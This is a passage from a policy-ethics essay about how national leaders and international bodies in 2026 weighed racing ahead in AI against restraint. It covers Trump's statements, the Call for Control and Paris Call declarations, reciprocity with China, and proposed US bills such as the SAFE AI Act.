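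Trump's tone softened after that. On 4 October he announced a government task force on AI (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, Reuters, November 2026). Taken literally, this concedes that a president may give up some of the country's lead, which the duty-to-race view denies. But one remark is weak evidence of his position, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations...*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

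He may have changed his mind during the autumn, or he may have been speaking to different audiences. American conduct was also inconsistent, as the sale of Nvidia chips to China showed.

### What other governments asked for

The day before Trump's UN speech, Norway and Finland led leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission in a joint appeal, which neither the United States nor China signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI became dangerously capable.

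President William Ruto of Kenya signed the appeal, and Kenya had also signed the Bletchley Declaration. An American president can therefore hardly assume that Kenyans silently accept the danger, although Ruto's signature does not show what individual Kenyans would accept. The appeal also asked governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Outsiders may reasonably want both protection and a share of the gains, but some policies that would make them safer, such as keeping powerful models secret, could limit their access to the technology.

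Countries with no lead to lose give up little by supporting restraint, so their support is weak evidence of what they would do in Washington's position. Some would also gain if the leading countries slowed down. At the UN General Assembly, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). France wants both stronger safeguards and a chance to catch up. Its safety concerns may still be sincere, but a French president whose country had a large lead might describe the duties of the office differently.

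Macron hosted the next declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November. Six countries signed it, along with ten companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for testing advanced models, named loss of control among the risks, and accepted a collective responsibility to "protect citizens, businesses and institutions" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The United States did not sign, and this promise means little for the American companies until their government sets such standards.

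Signatories published slightly different texts of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's version lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference may be an editing mistake, but it matters because checking compliance is probably the hardest part of any agreement on AI.

In September, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, compared AI with nuclear weapons and recalled that Cold War rivals had managed a shared danger to their existence. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Guterres speaks for an organisation of 193 states and has no national lead to protect, so he could put humanity first without facing the conflict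 that makes a president's decision hard.

No speaker used the names of the four views, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Statement | Whom the speakers claimed to serve | Main dangers they acknowledged | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Everyone | Catastrophic misuse or accident | Restraint-permission |
| Vance in Paris, 2025 | American workers, with allies as partners | Heavy regulation, authoritarian misuse | Duty-to-race |
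| *Winning the Race*, 2025 | The American people | Losing to rivals, misuse, unpredictable systems | Duty-to-race |
| China's action plan, 2025 | Humanity, especially developing countries | Uncontrolled AI, monopoly by a few countries | Restraint-permission |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Society, with fair access for all countries | AI escaping human control, unequal access | Duty-to-restrain |
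| Trump at the UN, September 2026 | Americans | International control of AI, an unspecified need for care | Duty-to-race |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Citizens, businesses and institutions | Misuse, loss of control | Restraint-permission |
| Guterres, September to November 2026 | Humanity | A shared danger to human existence | Duty-to-restrain |

The Call for Control is the least certain entry. If AI must stay under human control, a leader must give up an advantage that depends on a system nobody can control. But the signatories asked for tests and institutions, and never said anyone had to stop.

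Countries outside the race have some power over it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on every government to bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. The group's head, Aguirre (2026), addressed this demand to leaders who "want to protect their citizens" in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. So even a campaigner worried about all of humanity appealed to each leader's duty to the people at home. Exclusion would give a company with many foreign customers a reason to be careful, but it would do little to restrain a secret military project.

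### Restraint only if the rival restrains

Trump and Amodei both make American caution depend on China. A leader could hold such a condition as a principle, believing that the duties of office require not slowing down unless the rival does too, or as a bargaining position meant to get the rival to slow down.

The condition must have exceptions. If engineers were certain that the next American system would escape control, no duty to citizens could require the president to build it just because China was still developing one. Amodei seems to accept this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The condition therefore applies only to dangers below some threshold, which neither he nor Trump has specified.

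Reciprocity also fits some relationships better than others. If China breaks a promise to the United States, it weakens its own claim to American restraint, as Sidgwick would have agreed. But Kenya has broken no promise and built no rival system, so China's refusal to slow down cannot cancel whatever Americans owe Kenyans. That refusal may still mean that American restraint would not make Kenyans any safer, which would be a good reason for a president to reconsider restraint.

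The condition makes more sense as a bargaining position, because a government that promises to match its rival's restraint gives the rival a reason to hold back. For this to work, the rival has to know what to do, how inspectors would check compliance, and what it would get in return. The Baruch Plan of 1946 set out such terms. None of the public statements by Washington or Beijing described here did, although negotiators may have discussed terms in private.

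A leader who demands reciprocity but refuses to discuss it has, in practice, chosen against restraint. Trump came close to this in the refusal that The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October, although the two governments had made progress at a summit the week before. But the United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised, and in November Trump and Xi agreed on human control of major military decisions. These steps are modest and do not slow development, but they show that Trump thinks his office lets him reach agreements with a rival about AI, which is more than the harshest September statements suggested. On Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory, he may even have a duty to negotiate.

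Some safeguards don't depend on rivals adopting them too. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access without waiting for its competitors, because doing so barely reduced its lead. A president could require testing on the same basis, and insist on reciprocity only for long delays that might let China overtake the United States.

### How Congress could change the mandate

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

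Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

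The power to limit the pace matters because approval before release may come too late. A company could keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to build the next one. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay by one company would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

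AI companies now mostly decide how fast to go, and the president can persuade them but has no specific legal duty to limit their speed. A law like the SAFE AI Act would give that decision to the government. It would also weaken the objection that a leader who slows down is giving away something that belongs to the citizens, because their elected representatives would have authorised the slowdown. A president who believed the office required the largest possible lead would then have to explain why it did not require carrying out this law.

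If Congress told the regulator to consider only safety, the regulator would be in much the same position as Linda Keen at Chalk River, and would leave rivalry with China to the president and Congress. If Congress told it to protect the American lead as well, the conflict between safety and the lead would move to a less visible office. The president would probably keep a good deal of influence in either case, since the regulator would sit in a department whose head the president appoints.
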